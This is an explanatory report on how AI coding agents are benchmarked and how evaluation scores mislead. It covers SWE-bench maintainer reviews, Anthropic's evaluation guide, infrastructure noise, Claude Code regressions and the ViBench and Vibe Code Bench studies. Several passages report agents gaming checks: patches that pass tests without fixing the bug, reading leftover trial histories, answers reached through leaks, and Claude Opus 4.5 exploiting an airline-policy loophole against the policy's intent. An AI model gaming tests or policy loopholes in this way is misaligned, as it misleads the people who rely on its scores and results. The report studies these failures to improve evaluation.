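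Maintainers gave the main reason for each patch they rejected. Some patches had poor code quality, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not properly fix the issue. These failures are more serious because SWE-bench's tests are meant to catch them.

The reasons also show differences between models that the test scores don't show. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of patches pass the tests (61, 60 and 63), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had barely more patches accepted, because many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which SWE-bench does not measure.

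METR found no good evidence that the gap was closing with newer models. If anything, it was growing, because the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. That difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, so it could easily be chance. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR leaves out GPT-5 and keeps only models that led the benchmark when they came out. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to narrow. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the maintainers' verdicts are not direct evidence about the models that now score above 95%.

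METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers. Both estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate. The sevenfold difference still suggests that test scores can greatly overstate how much work an agent can take over.

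### Whether review comments would close the gap

Human developers often don't get a patch right the first time either. They revise most patches in response to maintainers' comments before a project merges them, whereas the agents in METR's study had a single attempt and no comments. METR acknowledges this and does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge. It expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems with style and standards.

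In the maintainers' opinion, many of the rejected patches evidently needed more than a small correction. The maintainers had also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, so METR tried a more generous standard that counted every patch rated above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches reached that level. The agents' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, whereas most of the gap should have disappeared if most of the rejected patches had needed only small corrections.

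Review comments also take someone's time. A reviewer can point out missing documentation in a few seconds, but has to read closely to notice that a patch passes the tests without fixing the bug. An agent that needs two rounds of review may still be very useful, but on the benchmark its task is finished before the first round. METR thinks this gap makes it slightly less surprising that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in its early 2025 trial.

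The objection therefore limits what METR's study proves about agents, but it doesn't justify the usual interpretation of SWE-bench scores. METR suggests measuring how long agents and people each take to finish a patch, which would be a more direct test.

### Fresh tasks

SWE-rebench, a newer benchmark, addresses contamination by continually collecting new tasks from GitHub, which models have had little chance to train on. Its team also runs every model itself, with the same simple scaffold and prompts. The team argues that developers who test their own models can tune a scaffold to the benchmark, retry failed tasks or report only their best run.

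In the February 2026 round, agents attempted 57 new tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 64.4%, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. The difference is about half a task. AI-Radar reported that Opus 4.6 had scored 51.7% a month earlier on a different set of 48 tasks. The model was the same, so the rise of almost 14 points must come from the tasks or from chance. Scores from one round are useful for comparing models, but a rise between rounds isn't evidence of progress.

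Fresh tasks also don't make the tests fairer, since the tests still come from developers' pull requests. Collecting many tasks makes it harder for people to check them. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes an automated process that produced 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 programming languages, with automatic filters instead of manual review.

### Features written for the test

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, replaces the developers' tests as well as their issues. According to Epoch AI, engineers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch for 91 active open-source repositories and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model can't have learned the answer from the project's code. For each task, the engineers also wrote a program that checks what the finished software does, rather than how the agent built it.

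One task is to extend a small programming language called ABS so that users can select, for instance, every second item in a list. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the instructions are brief but the solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 58%, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 5%. The first two models ranked in the opposite order on SWE-bench Verified, where Opus 4.8 had beaten GPT-5.5 by six points in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent.

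### Tasks from real coding sessions

Developers now often build software by talking to an agent, and the records of these conversations contain requests that never appear in a GitHub issue. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turned such records into CropChat, a benchmark of 242 tasks from 61 public repositories in 14 programming languages.

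Language models did most of the work of building the tasks. They matched conversations with the code changes that resulted and grouped those that served the same goal. For each group, they wrote one set of instructions containing every requirement that still applied at the end. Developers seldom state every requirement at the start. In 87.6% of the tasks in CropChat and a smaller company benchmark, some requirements came from later messages. The agent under test receives the complete list, so it doesn't have to discover what the developer wants as it works.

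Most of the original code changes had no suitable tests, so a model wrote new ones. The researchers had it revise any test that accepted a deliberately broken version of the solution. Another agent then attempted the task without seeing the solution, and the model revised the tests again if they seemed to misjudge the attempt.

To succeed, a patch must pass these tests and also get a good enough grade from a model for its clarity, design and fit with the rest of the codebase. The best of 12 combinations of model and scaffold, Kimi K3 in Codex, solved 39.3% of the tasks on the first attempt and 23.8% on all three. For 26% of the tasks, no combination succeeded on any attempt. The comparison covered four models and left out GPT-6 Astra and all Claude models.

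Only 2.1% of the CropChat patches that passed the tests failed the quality check, whereas METR's maintainers would have rejected more than half of the passing patches they reviewed, before any adjustment. Newer models may write tidier code, but the model that graded quality may also be far more lenient than a maintainer. On 56 tasks from a company's private codebase, which had stricter conventions, 12.6% of passing patches failed the same check. Four of the company's engineers approved nearly all of the grading criteria they examined, but they did not audit the model's grades.

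Lu and colleagues also measured how often tests misjudge code. They took patches by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Terra, had GPT-6 Astra label each one correct or incorrect, and compared the labels with the test results. The figures for SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE come from 50 tasks each. The CropChat figures come from 30 tasks whose tests had needed revision, so they probably overstate how often CropChat's tests misjudge code overall.

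| Tests | Correct patches rejected | Incorrect patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSWE | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| CropChat, before revision | 68.0% | 8.1% |
| CropChat, after revision | 34.0% | 24.3% |

Revising CropChat's tests halved the share of correct patches they rejected but tripled the share of incorrect patches they accepted, because tests that allow more kinds of solution can also let more mistakes through.

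According to Astra, SWE-bench Pro's tests misjudged 54 of Terra's 150 patches. The wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancelled out, so Terra scored 54.7% when 53.3% of its patches were correct. DeepSWE's tests misjudged only 31 of 150 patches, but 26 of those were incorrect patches that passed, so Terra scored 26% when Astra considered only 12% correct. DeepSWE's tests were therefore more accurate on individual patches but less accurate about how often Terra succeeded. Astra is a language model, and if it was too strict, DeepSWE's tests are less lenient than they appear.

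## How Anthropic builds and checks its agent evaluations

A company that sells an agent needs to know whether a change to the product broke something that used to work, and public benchmarks are of little help with that. In January 2026 Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published a guide to building evaluations, which are sets of tasks and graders that a team reruns whenever it changes its agent. The guide is based on Anthropic's own work and that of its customers. Like most of the evidence in this section, it is a company's account of its own practice, and it includes no figures for how often the evaluations reveal a fault before users find it.

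### Capability and regression evaluations

Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations from regression evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do well. It should start with tasks the agent mostly fails, so there is room for improvement. A regression evaluation checks that the agent can still do everything it used to. Its pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop means something has probably broken.

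Tasks can move from a capability evaluation to a regression evaluation. After an agent saturates a set of tasks, the team keeps running them to detect any decline. For example, if a model's score on SWE-bench Verified suddenly fell from 97% to 90%, its developer would know that something was wrong.

A high pass rate also makes a decline easier to detect, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, its score over 100 trials has a standard error of 5 points. At 98%, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a 5-point fall is much less likely to be due to chance. However, tasks with such high pass rates are easy for the agent, so a fault that only affects harder work may not lower the score.

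Claude Code's developers began without evaluations and relied on feedback from employees and outside users. They later added evaluations for narrow behaviors, such as concise answers and file editing, then for broader ones, such as over-engineering (writing more elaborate code than the job needs). A capability evaluation can also be too easy from the start. Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests covered only code written in a single answer and didn't measure the model's gains on longer tasks.

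### Turning failures into tasks

Anthropic says a team can start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. The team can find them in its bug tracker, in support requests and among the checks staff already do by hand before each release. A small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Later changes have smaller effects, so the team needs more and harder tasks to detect them.

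Each task should be clear enough that two experts would independently agree on whether an attempt passes. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs done in a terminal, required a script but didn't specify where to save it, and the tests checked only one location. Each task also needs a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable. If a leading model fails a task in all 100 trials, Anthropic advises the team to suspect first that the task is flawed.

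A grader that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct solutions. Every SWE-bench task has a reference solution, the developers' own patch, and OpenAI still found many tests that reject valid alternatives. A team would learn more by also testing a solution from somebody who hadn't seen the reference.

The tasks should include cases where the agent should do something and cases where it shouldn't. If a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, it may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. For Claude's chat application, Anthropic wrote some questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and others the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The team needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right.

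Some of Anthropic's internal evaluations did not start each trial from a clean environment, and Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left by earlier trials. Anthropic does not say how large the advantage was, but similar leaks can raise scores substantially. When Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Shared machines can also lower scores. If several trials fail because the same machine ran out of memory, those failures are not independent evidence about the agent.

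Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced and ignoring how it got there. Graders that require particular tool calls in a particular order tend to fail agents that find a good approach nobody had thought of. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

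When a language model grades an agent's work, Anthropic suggests letting it answer "Unknown" if it lacks information and having it judge each quality separately. Once the grader's verdicts closely match those of human experts, the company considers occasional human review enough. That may be too little when a new model is being tested, because its work can differ from the work on which the experts checked the grader.

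Finally, someone has to read transcripts, because they usually show whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution, which a score alone doesn't show. Anthropic built software for viewing transcripts, and its staff don't take a score at face value until someone has read some of them.

### One task with several graders

Anthropic illustrates the choice of graders with an invented task in which the agent has to fix a program that lets people log in with an empty password. The example uses five graders.

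| Grader | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Tests | The program rejects an empty password and a missing one |
| Language model | The code meets written criteria for quality |
| Code-checking programs | The code is free of style faults, mismatched data types and common security weaknesses |
| Check of the final state | The security log has an entry for a blocked login |
| Check of tool calls | The agent read a file in the login code, edited a file and ran tests |

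The harness also records how many turns, tool calls and tokens the agent uses and how quickly it responds, but these don't affect whether the agent passes.

Suppose an agent adds a line that rejects empty passwords but doesn't log the attempt. Its patch passes the tests but fails the check of the final state. The trial fails if the team requires every grader to pass, but it may succeed if the team adds up weighted scores and sets a threshold.

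The tool-call check goes against Anthropic's advice to ignore how the agent reaches its result. An agent that read the login code with a terminal command instead of the file-reading tool would fail the check for no good reason. Anthropic says it included every type of grader for illustration, and that real coding evaluations usually rely on tests for correctness and a language model for quality.

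A patch that rejected every login, even with the right password, would also pass both tests and fill the security log with blocked attempts. The language model might detect this, but it would be much safer to add a third test that checks that the right password still works. SWE-bench includes pass-to-pass tests for this reason.

### Scores that misled

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. In its hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code, installs whatever the code needs, runs it and answers questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. After Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, investigated, the score rose to 95%.

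Anthropic attributes the rise to corrected grading and a less constrained scaffold, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The benchmark's team gives the breakdown in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Replacing the team's standard scaffold with Claude Code raised the score to 78%, which was about two thirds of the rise, and correcting the grading added the other 17 points.

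The grading faults came from how the team set the range of accepted answers. It had run each task three times by hand and calculated the range from the three results. When all three were identical, the range was a single value, and a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Anthropic gives the example of an answer of 96.12 that failed because the grader required 96.124991. Other tasks were ambiguous, and one relied on a dataset that was no longer online. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks by hand, accepted them all, and removed a ninth task. Nobody had noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to be affected.

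Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. The team suspects that Anthropic tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code. The 95% isn't comparable with other agents' scores, because the team's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a hand-checked score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The 78% is fairer to compare.

In another case, Opus 4.5 failed a task because it found a solution the grader didn't allow for. The task came from the airline customer-service section of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline doesn't allow, so the agent passes only if it refuses. Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the ticket, since passengers may change cabin, and then changed the flight.

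In its guide, Anthropic calls this a better solution for the user. It was more guarded in the Opus 4.5 system card, the report on abilities and risks published with the model, where it wrote that the model exploited loopholes even when this conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. An airline that sells cheap tickets on condition that nobody changes them might well agree with the grader. The task was at fault because it did not specify whether the policy's wording or its purpose should count.

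Anthropic fixed the loopholes and several other faults in the airline tasks and submitted the corrected version to the benchmark's developers. Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 70.0% to 77.4%, so a near tie became a lead of about ten points for Opus, the newer model. The corrections may all be justified, but someone outside Anthropic should check them if the scores are used to compare Claude with a rival.

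Anthropic reported a simpler fault in METR's time-horizon tasks. The instructions for several tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Claude and other models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. In January 2026, METR (2026) removed 15 of its 170 tasks and updated 53 others, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. METR did not mention this fault in its announcement.

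In the CORE-Bench, airline and METR cases, the fault had made Claude look worse than it was. Anthropic's staff have more reason to investigate a score that seems too low, so faults that raise Claude's scores may go uncorrected for longer. Anthropic does sometimes correct scores that are too high. In a revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it lowered a score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 86.81% to 86.57%. It had found 11 cases in which the agents reached an answer in an unintended way, and when it reran those problems without the leaks, 8 answers were still correct.

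### Computing resources and small leads

Scores can also change when the model, tasks and graders stay the same. Anthropic noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its infrastructure. Each Terminal-Bench task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded that amount, but the official leaderboard runs on a service that lets containers exceed it briefly.

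Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect by running the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. Everything else stayed the same, including the Claude model. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points, more than chance would explain.

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6, so agents were solving tasks they couldn't solve before.

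One such task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some agents start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents code the mathematics themselves using only what comes with Python, which takes far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use little memory, while a generous one also lets agents succeed by using heavy tools well.

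Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks, with ten trials on each.

Anthropic concludes that a lead of less than 3 points deserves scepticism unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. By that standard, the Terminal-Bench lead it reported earlier in the system card for Opus 4.5 means little. Opus 4.5 scored 59.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 58.1%, but OpenAI's figure came from a different scaffold and hosting environment. Anthropic could not reproduce that figure because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not yet publicly available.

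The 3-point threshold is only a rule of thumb. Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models, and much of the effect should cancel out when one evaluator runs every model on the same equipment with the same resources. The threshold matters more when a leaderboard combines self-reported scores from different companies.

Chance can produce gaps of similar size even on the same equipment. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trials on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even when they set the models to choose their most probable words. If two equally good agents are each run once, and the standard deviation of each agent's score is 1.5 points, their scores will differ by 3 points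 or more about one time in six. Averaging five runs of each, as Anthropic did for most results in the Opus 4.5 system card, makes such a gap very unlikely.

### What users noticed first

Anthropic's evaluations have twice failed to prevent a decline in Claude Code that users noticed. Users first complained in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces these complaints to three faults in the systems that run the company's models. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third could make a model skip the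 most probable next word.

Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a syntax error, reads the error message and corrects the line still passes the task, but its user waits longer. Grading only the result hides such a decline. Turn and token counts would be more likely to reveal it, but the harness in the login example records them without grading them.

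Complaints returned in March 2026. Anthropic attributed them to three product changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its evaluations, medium reasoning had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. But users preferred the better results. Anthropic had misjudged how much they would mind the decline, and it reversed the change on 7 April.

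The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money by having Claude Code delete the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had done things. Reviewers, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug, and the company took more than a week to find it. An evaluation is poorly suited to finding such a bug if each trial starts afresh and runs without a pause, because the session is never idle long enough to trigger it.

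On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing beforehand had shown no decline. After complaints, the company removed its instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

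A drop of that size is hard to detect with a small evaluation. With 50 tasks and one trial per task, each task is worth 2 points. If an agent passes about half its tasks, a team needs roughly 2,200 independent trials of each version for a 3-point difference to reach twice its standard error. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, but 20 to 50 tasks taken from past failures will not be enough for a mature product.

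InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's evaluations caught none of the three problems, but this is too sweeping given what they showed about the reduced reasoning. InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed transcripts from 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude's working habits had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms match closely.

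The software developer Willison (2026) points out that the models had not changed. The problems were in the scaffold, so other companies' software that called the models directly was unaffected. A benchmark that ran the same models in mini-SWE-agent would therefore have shown no decline while Claude Code's users were complaining.

In its January guide, Anthropic argued that no single method catches every fault, and compared the methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. It recommends automated evaluations before a release and monitoring of real use afterwards. For important changes it adds A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the outcomes. It also recommends that people read samples of transcripts every week and that trained raters occasionally grade the agent's work.

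Checks that miss the same faults can't make up for one another, and this was part of the problem in 2026. Many of Anthropic's staff used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the memory bug harder to reproduce internally. User feedback was the method that worked, but it was slow. In both years, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation.

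An A/B test might have revealed the effect of the shorter answers, since it compares what happens to real users with and without a change. Such tests take days or weeks and need many users. Monitoring provides much more data. For one study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, partly to see whether the work succeeded. But real sessions have no reference solution, so it is harder to tell whether the agent did the job.

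After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. The 2026 problems were mostly of a different kind. In response, Anthropic promised to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and to gradually release any change that might make the agent less capable. It also said more of its staff would use the exact version the public gets.

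## ViBench: Replit's test of whole web applications

Replit sells an agent to people who want software but may not know how to write it. The customer describes an application in ordinary language and the agent writes all the code, which is known as vibe coding. The customer has no codebase or tests, and judges the agent by whether the finished application works. SWE-bench doesn't test for this, since its tasks all start from an established codebase.

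To fill the gap, Replit published ViBench at the 2026 ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems. Seven of the paper's 20 authors work for Georgian, an investment firm with a stake in Replit.

### From users' applications to tasks

The team began with applications that Replit's users had already built. According to Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check*, an account by one of the Georgian authors, it worked from anonymised versions and wrote a plain-English requirements document for each task. The document describes what the application should do for its users, and the agent chooses the programming language, database, page design and code structure.

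The team also wrote test plans, which describe in plain English what a user would do with the finished product and what should happen. One plan covers booking an appointment, another listing an item for sale, and another playing a round of the party game Mafia. The published study covers 15 applications from different fields.

The applications in ViBench are realistic because people wanted them enough to build them, but the instructions are less typical. Replit's users usually start with a basic idea, according to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of Replit's blog posts, whereas the agent in ViBench receives a finished requirements document. SWE-bench Verified involves a similar compromise because it leaves out vague issues.

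### How the evaluator works

SWE-bench's hidden tests call parts of the program by name, which doesn't work when every agent chooses its own names. Ordinary automatic browser tests have the same problem because they look for a button at a particular place in the page's code, and two agents will rarely put it in the same place.

ViBench's grader is therefore an agent too. It controls a web browser through Playwright, a tool for operating browsers from code, and works in a notebook, which runs a few lines of code at a time and keeps the results. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's own description, explains how a test proceeds.

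Replit's system first starts the finished application in an isolated environment. The evaluator reads a step of the test plan, inspects the page to find out how this application handles it, and writes a little code to click, type or upload a file. It runs the code and compares what changed with the expected result in the plan. Then it moves to the next step, using what it has learned about the application so far.

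Because the evaluator can write code, it can also test features that are hard to check by clicking alone. It can simulate a lost internet connection, for example, or act as several users with separate accounts. Replit copies the whole environment so that many tests can run at once without affecting one another.

### A round of Mafia

In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and choose someone to eliminate each night. Each day, all surviving players vote on whom to eject. A test plan for an online version might look like this (the details are invented for illustration).

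The evaluator opens five browser sessions and joins the same game under a different name in each. It starts the game and checks that each player sees exactly one role. In the mafia player's session, it chooses a victim. It then checks that the other sessions announce the death and that the victim can no longer vote. Finally, it has the survivors vote out the mafia player and checks that the game declares the other players winners.

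One agent might build this as a table of cards and another as a chat room with buttons, and both should pass. An application fails if the dead player can still vote, even if everything else works, because ViBench's main measure is the share of applications that are fully correct on the first attempt.

Which faults count still depends on the plan. For example, an application that shows everybody who the mafia are could pass if the plan has no step for checking the other players' screens during the night.

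### How well the evaluator agrees with people

Zhong and colleagues found that the evaluator's verdicts matched those of human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps, or all but about 11. That is very good for a grader built on a language model, but it is less reassuring than it looks for two reasons.

An application has to pass every step, so a single mistake by the evaluator can fail an application that works. If the evaluator wrongly failed 1% of working steps, and these mistakes were independent, a flawless application with 20 steps would have an 18% chance of failing. In practice mistakes probably cluster in a few awkward features, which would make that chance smaller.

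Agreement is also easy to reach when most steps have the same result. If 95% of the steps had worked, an evaluator that passed everything without looking would have agreed with the experts 95% of the time. The share of broken steps that the evaluator noticed would be a more useful figure.

### Building and extending

ViBench tests agents in three settings. In the first, the agent builds an application from scratch. In the second, it adds a feature to a sound reference application that every model receives. In the third, which the team calls Vibe-on-Vibe, it adds the feature to an application that the same model built earlier. In the Mafia example, an agent might build the game and later add a doctor who can save one player each night, either to the reference version or to its own.

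Vibe-on-Vibe is closest to what Replit's customers do, since they usually ask for something, try it and ask for more. SWE-bench has no equivalent.

Models did better when they added a feature to the reference application than when they built an application from scratch. A reference application already has working accounts, storage and navigation, so there is much less to get wrong. This result is evidence against Vaezipoor's view that extending an application is inherently harder than building one because the agent first has to learn how the existing code works.

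The advantage shrank or vanished when models extended their own work. Seven of the nine models did worse in this setting, and far more attempts failed completely. The count of seven is not strong evidence by itself, because at least seven of nine would do worse about 9% of the time if each model were equally likely to do better or worse. But the rise in complete failures makes chance a less likely explanation.

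The reason they did worse is less clear. A model's first version may be missing something that the new feature needs, or it may work but have code that is hard to change. One could separate these explanations by looking only at cases where the first version had passed all its tests.

### Results for nine models

Zhong and colleagues tested five closed models and four open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a fully correct result in 46% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 42%. No open-weight model exceeded 12%, and some failed completely in up to 40% of cases. The same open-weight models were competitive on SWE-bench.

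The abstract gives the size of the study as "nine models" and "105 artifacts", meaning finished applications or extensions. The 105 is almost certainly the number for each model rather than the total. Vaezipoor gives the two best scores more exactly as 45.7% and 41.9%, which are 48 and 44 out of 105. Also, 105 is seven for each of the 15 applications, but it can't be divided equally among nine models.

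With 105 results, a score near 45% has a standard error of about five points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.457 \times 0.543}{105}} \approx 0.049.$$

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.2 by four results, or 3.8 points. The standard error of that difference is about 6.8 points if the two sets of results are independent. Both models faced the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but seven results from one application provide less information than seven from different applications. Either way, the study doesn't establish that Opus 4.6 is better than GPT-5.2 at this work. The 30-point gap between GPT-5.2 and the best open-weight model, however, is far too large to be chance.

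### The later leaderboard

By May 2026, ViBench's public leaderboard showed Claude Opus 4.8 at 87.8% and GPT-5.5 at 86.5%. Vaezipoor takes this as a sign that agents have become better at building whole applications. Compared with the 46% in the paper, the best score appears to have nearly doubled within months.

However, the two sets of results come from different tests. The leaderboard covers 24 applications instead of the paper's 15 and only tests building them from scratch, while the paper's headline figures appear to combine all three settings. Dropping the extension tasks should have lowered the scores, if anything, but the totals don't show how hard the added applications are.

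The measure also seems to have changed. If a model builds each of 24 applications once and the score is the share that are fully correct, it can score 87.5% (21 of 24) or 91.7% (22 of 24) but nothing in between. Repeated attempts allow more values, but a score of 87.8% would require at least 12 attempts at every application, unless some attempts are missing from the count. The leaderboard score more likely includes credit for partly correct applications, for instance by averaging the share of tests that each one passes.

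Partial credit can greatly change a score. In *Vibe Code Bench*, Vals AI's benchmark of the same kind of work, the five best models in the original study passed an average of 56% of the tests, but only 8.8% of the applications they built passed all of them. The rise from 46% to 87.8% therefore can't be used to measure progress. Running Opus 4.6 with the leaderboard's tasks and scoring would show how much of the rise is real.

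### Vibe Code Bench

*Vibe Code Bench* shows the trend better because its tasks have stayed the same while models have changed. It appeared in March 2026 and was presented at the same conference as ViBench. It has 100 specifications, 50 of them held out as a test set. GPT-5 drafted them from ideas such as startup proposals and common company needs, and two product managers revised each one. They describe applications such as a habit tracker, a parking reservation service and a tool for approving company purchases.

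| | ViBench (paper) | Vibe Code Bench (paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 15 | 100, of which 50 count toward the score |
| Origin | Applications by Replit's users | Ideas that a model drafted and people revised |
| Technology | The agent's choice | The same set of tools for everyone |
| Work | Building and extending | Building only |
| Main score | Share of results that are fully correct | Average share of tests passed |
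| Best score | 46% | 61.8% |

The agent has up to five hours per application. Another agent then runs 6 to 23 tests in a browser, such as creating an account, writing a post and commenting on it. In the original study, an application passed a test if at least 90% of the steps succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex came first with 61.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.6% and GPT-5.2 with 53.5%, each with a standard error of four to five points.

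The study supports ViBench's finding about open-weight models. MiniMax M2.5 was 2.8 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench but 42.7 points behind on Vibe Code Bench, probably because building an application requires many different parts to work together. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71% of the tests for applications that needed no outside services, but 30% for the seven that had to send email and take payments. In applications that started successfully, almost half of the failed tests failed because the agent had left out a feature.

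Models that tested their own applications in a browser more often also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72. GPT-5.2 used the browser 26.4 times per application, compared with 9.4 times for GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 16 points lower. A stronger model may test more and also write better code, so this doesn't prove that more testing would have helped the weaker ones.

#### Results in December 2026

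Scores have risen a lot since March. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) gives results as of 3 December for 53 models, all run in the OpenHands scaffold. The original study also used OpenHands, in a modified version. The table compares each company's best model in the two sets of results.

| Company | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 57.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 83.5% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
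| Google | 32.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 80.2% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| OpenAI | 61.8% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 79.5% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| MiniMax | 14.9% (M2.5) | 76.4% (M4) |
| DeepSeek | 5.1% (V3.2) | 74.6% (V4.1 Flash 1017) |

The grading became stricter in between. Since 23 November, an application has passed a test only if every step succeeds. Vals AI also removed faulty steps and added a second model that reviews each failure, both of which should raise scores. But all scores fell when it regraded the applications that models had already built. The best score would therefore probably have risen by more than 22 points if the grading had stayed the same.

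The team put the original models' transcripts and finished applications online in March, and later models may have trained on them. Memorized examples could raise those models' scores, though less than on SWE-bench, because an agent still has to produce a complete working application. Vals AI notes that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test.

ViBench's paper reported weak results for open-weight models, but those results no longer show how well the models' developers are doing. DeepSeek's newest entry is nine points behind the leader and costs $0.58 per application, compared with $22.13 for Claude Fable 5.2. The top six models are within five points of one another, so their order means little.

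#### When evaluators disagree

The Vibe Code Bench team also had people and models grade the same 18 applications. As mentioned earlier, pairs of graders agreed on 31.8% to 93.6% of steps. The lowest agreement was between GPT-5.2 and one of the human reviewers, and the highest was between two humans. Without GPT-5.2, every pair agreed on at least 83.7% of steps.

Human reviewers agreed with one another on 88.6% to 93.6% of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team chose as its evaluator, agreed with them on an average of 86.4%, and GPT-5.2 on 36.1%. Random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, so GPT-5.2 must have been repeating the same kind of mistake, perhaps recording a failure whenever it couldn't operate a page. GPT-5.2 was also about 16 times cheaper to run than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with the human reviewers almost as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, so a team that chose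 its evaluator by price would have got very misleading scores.

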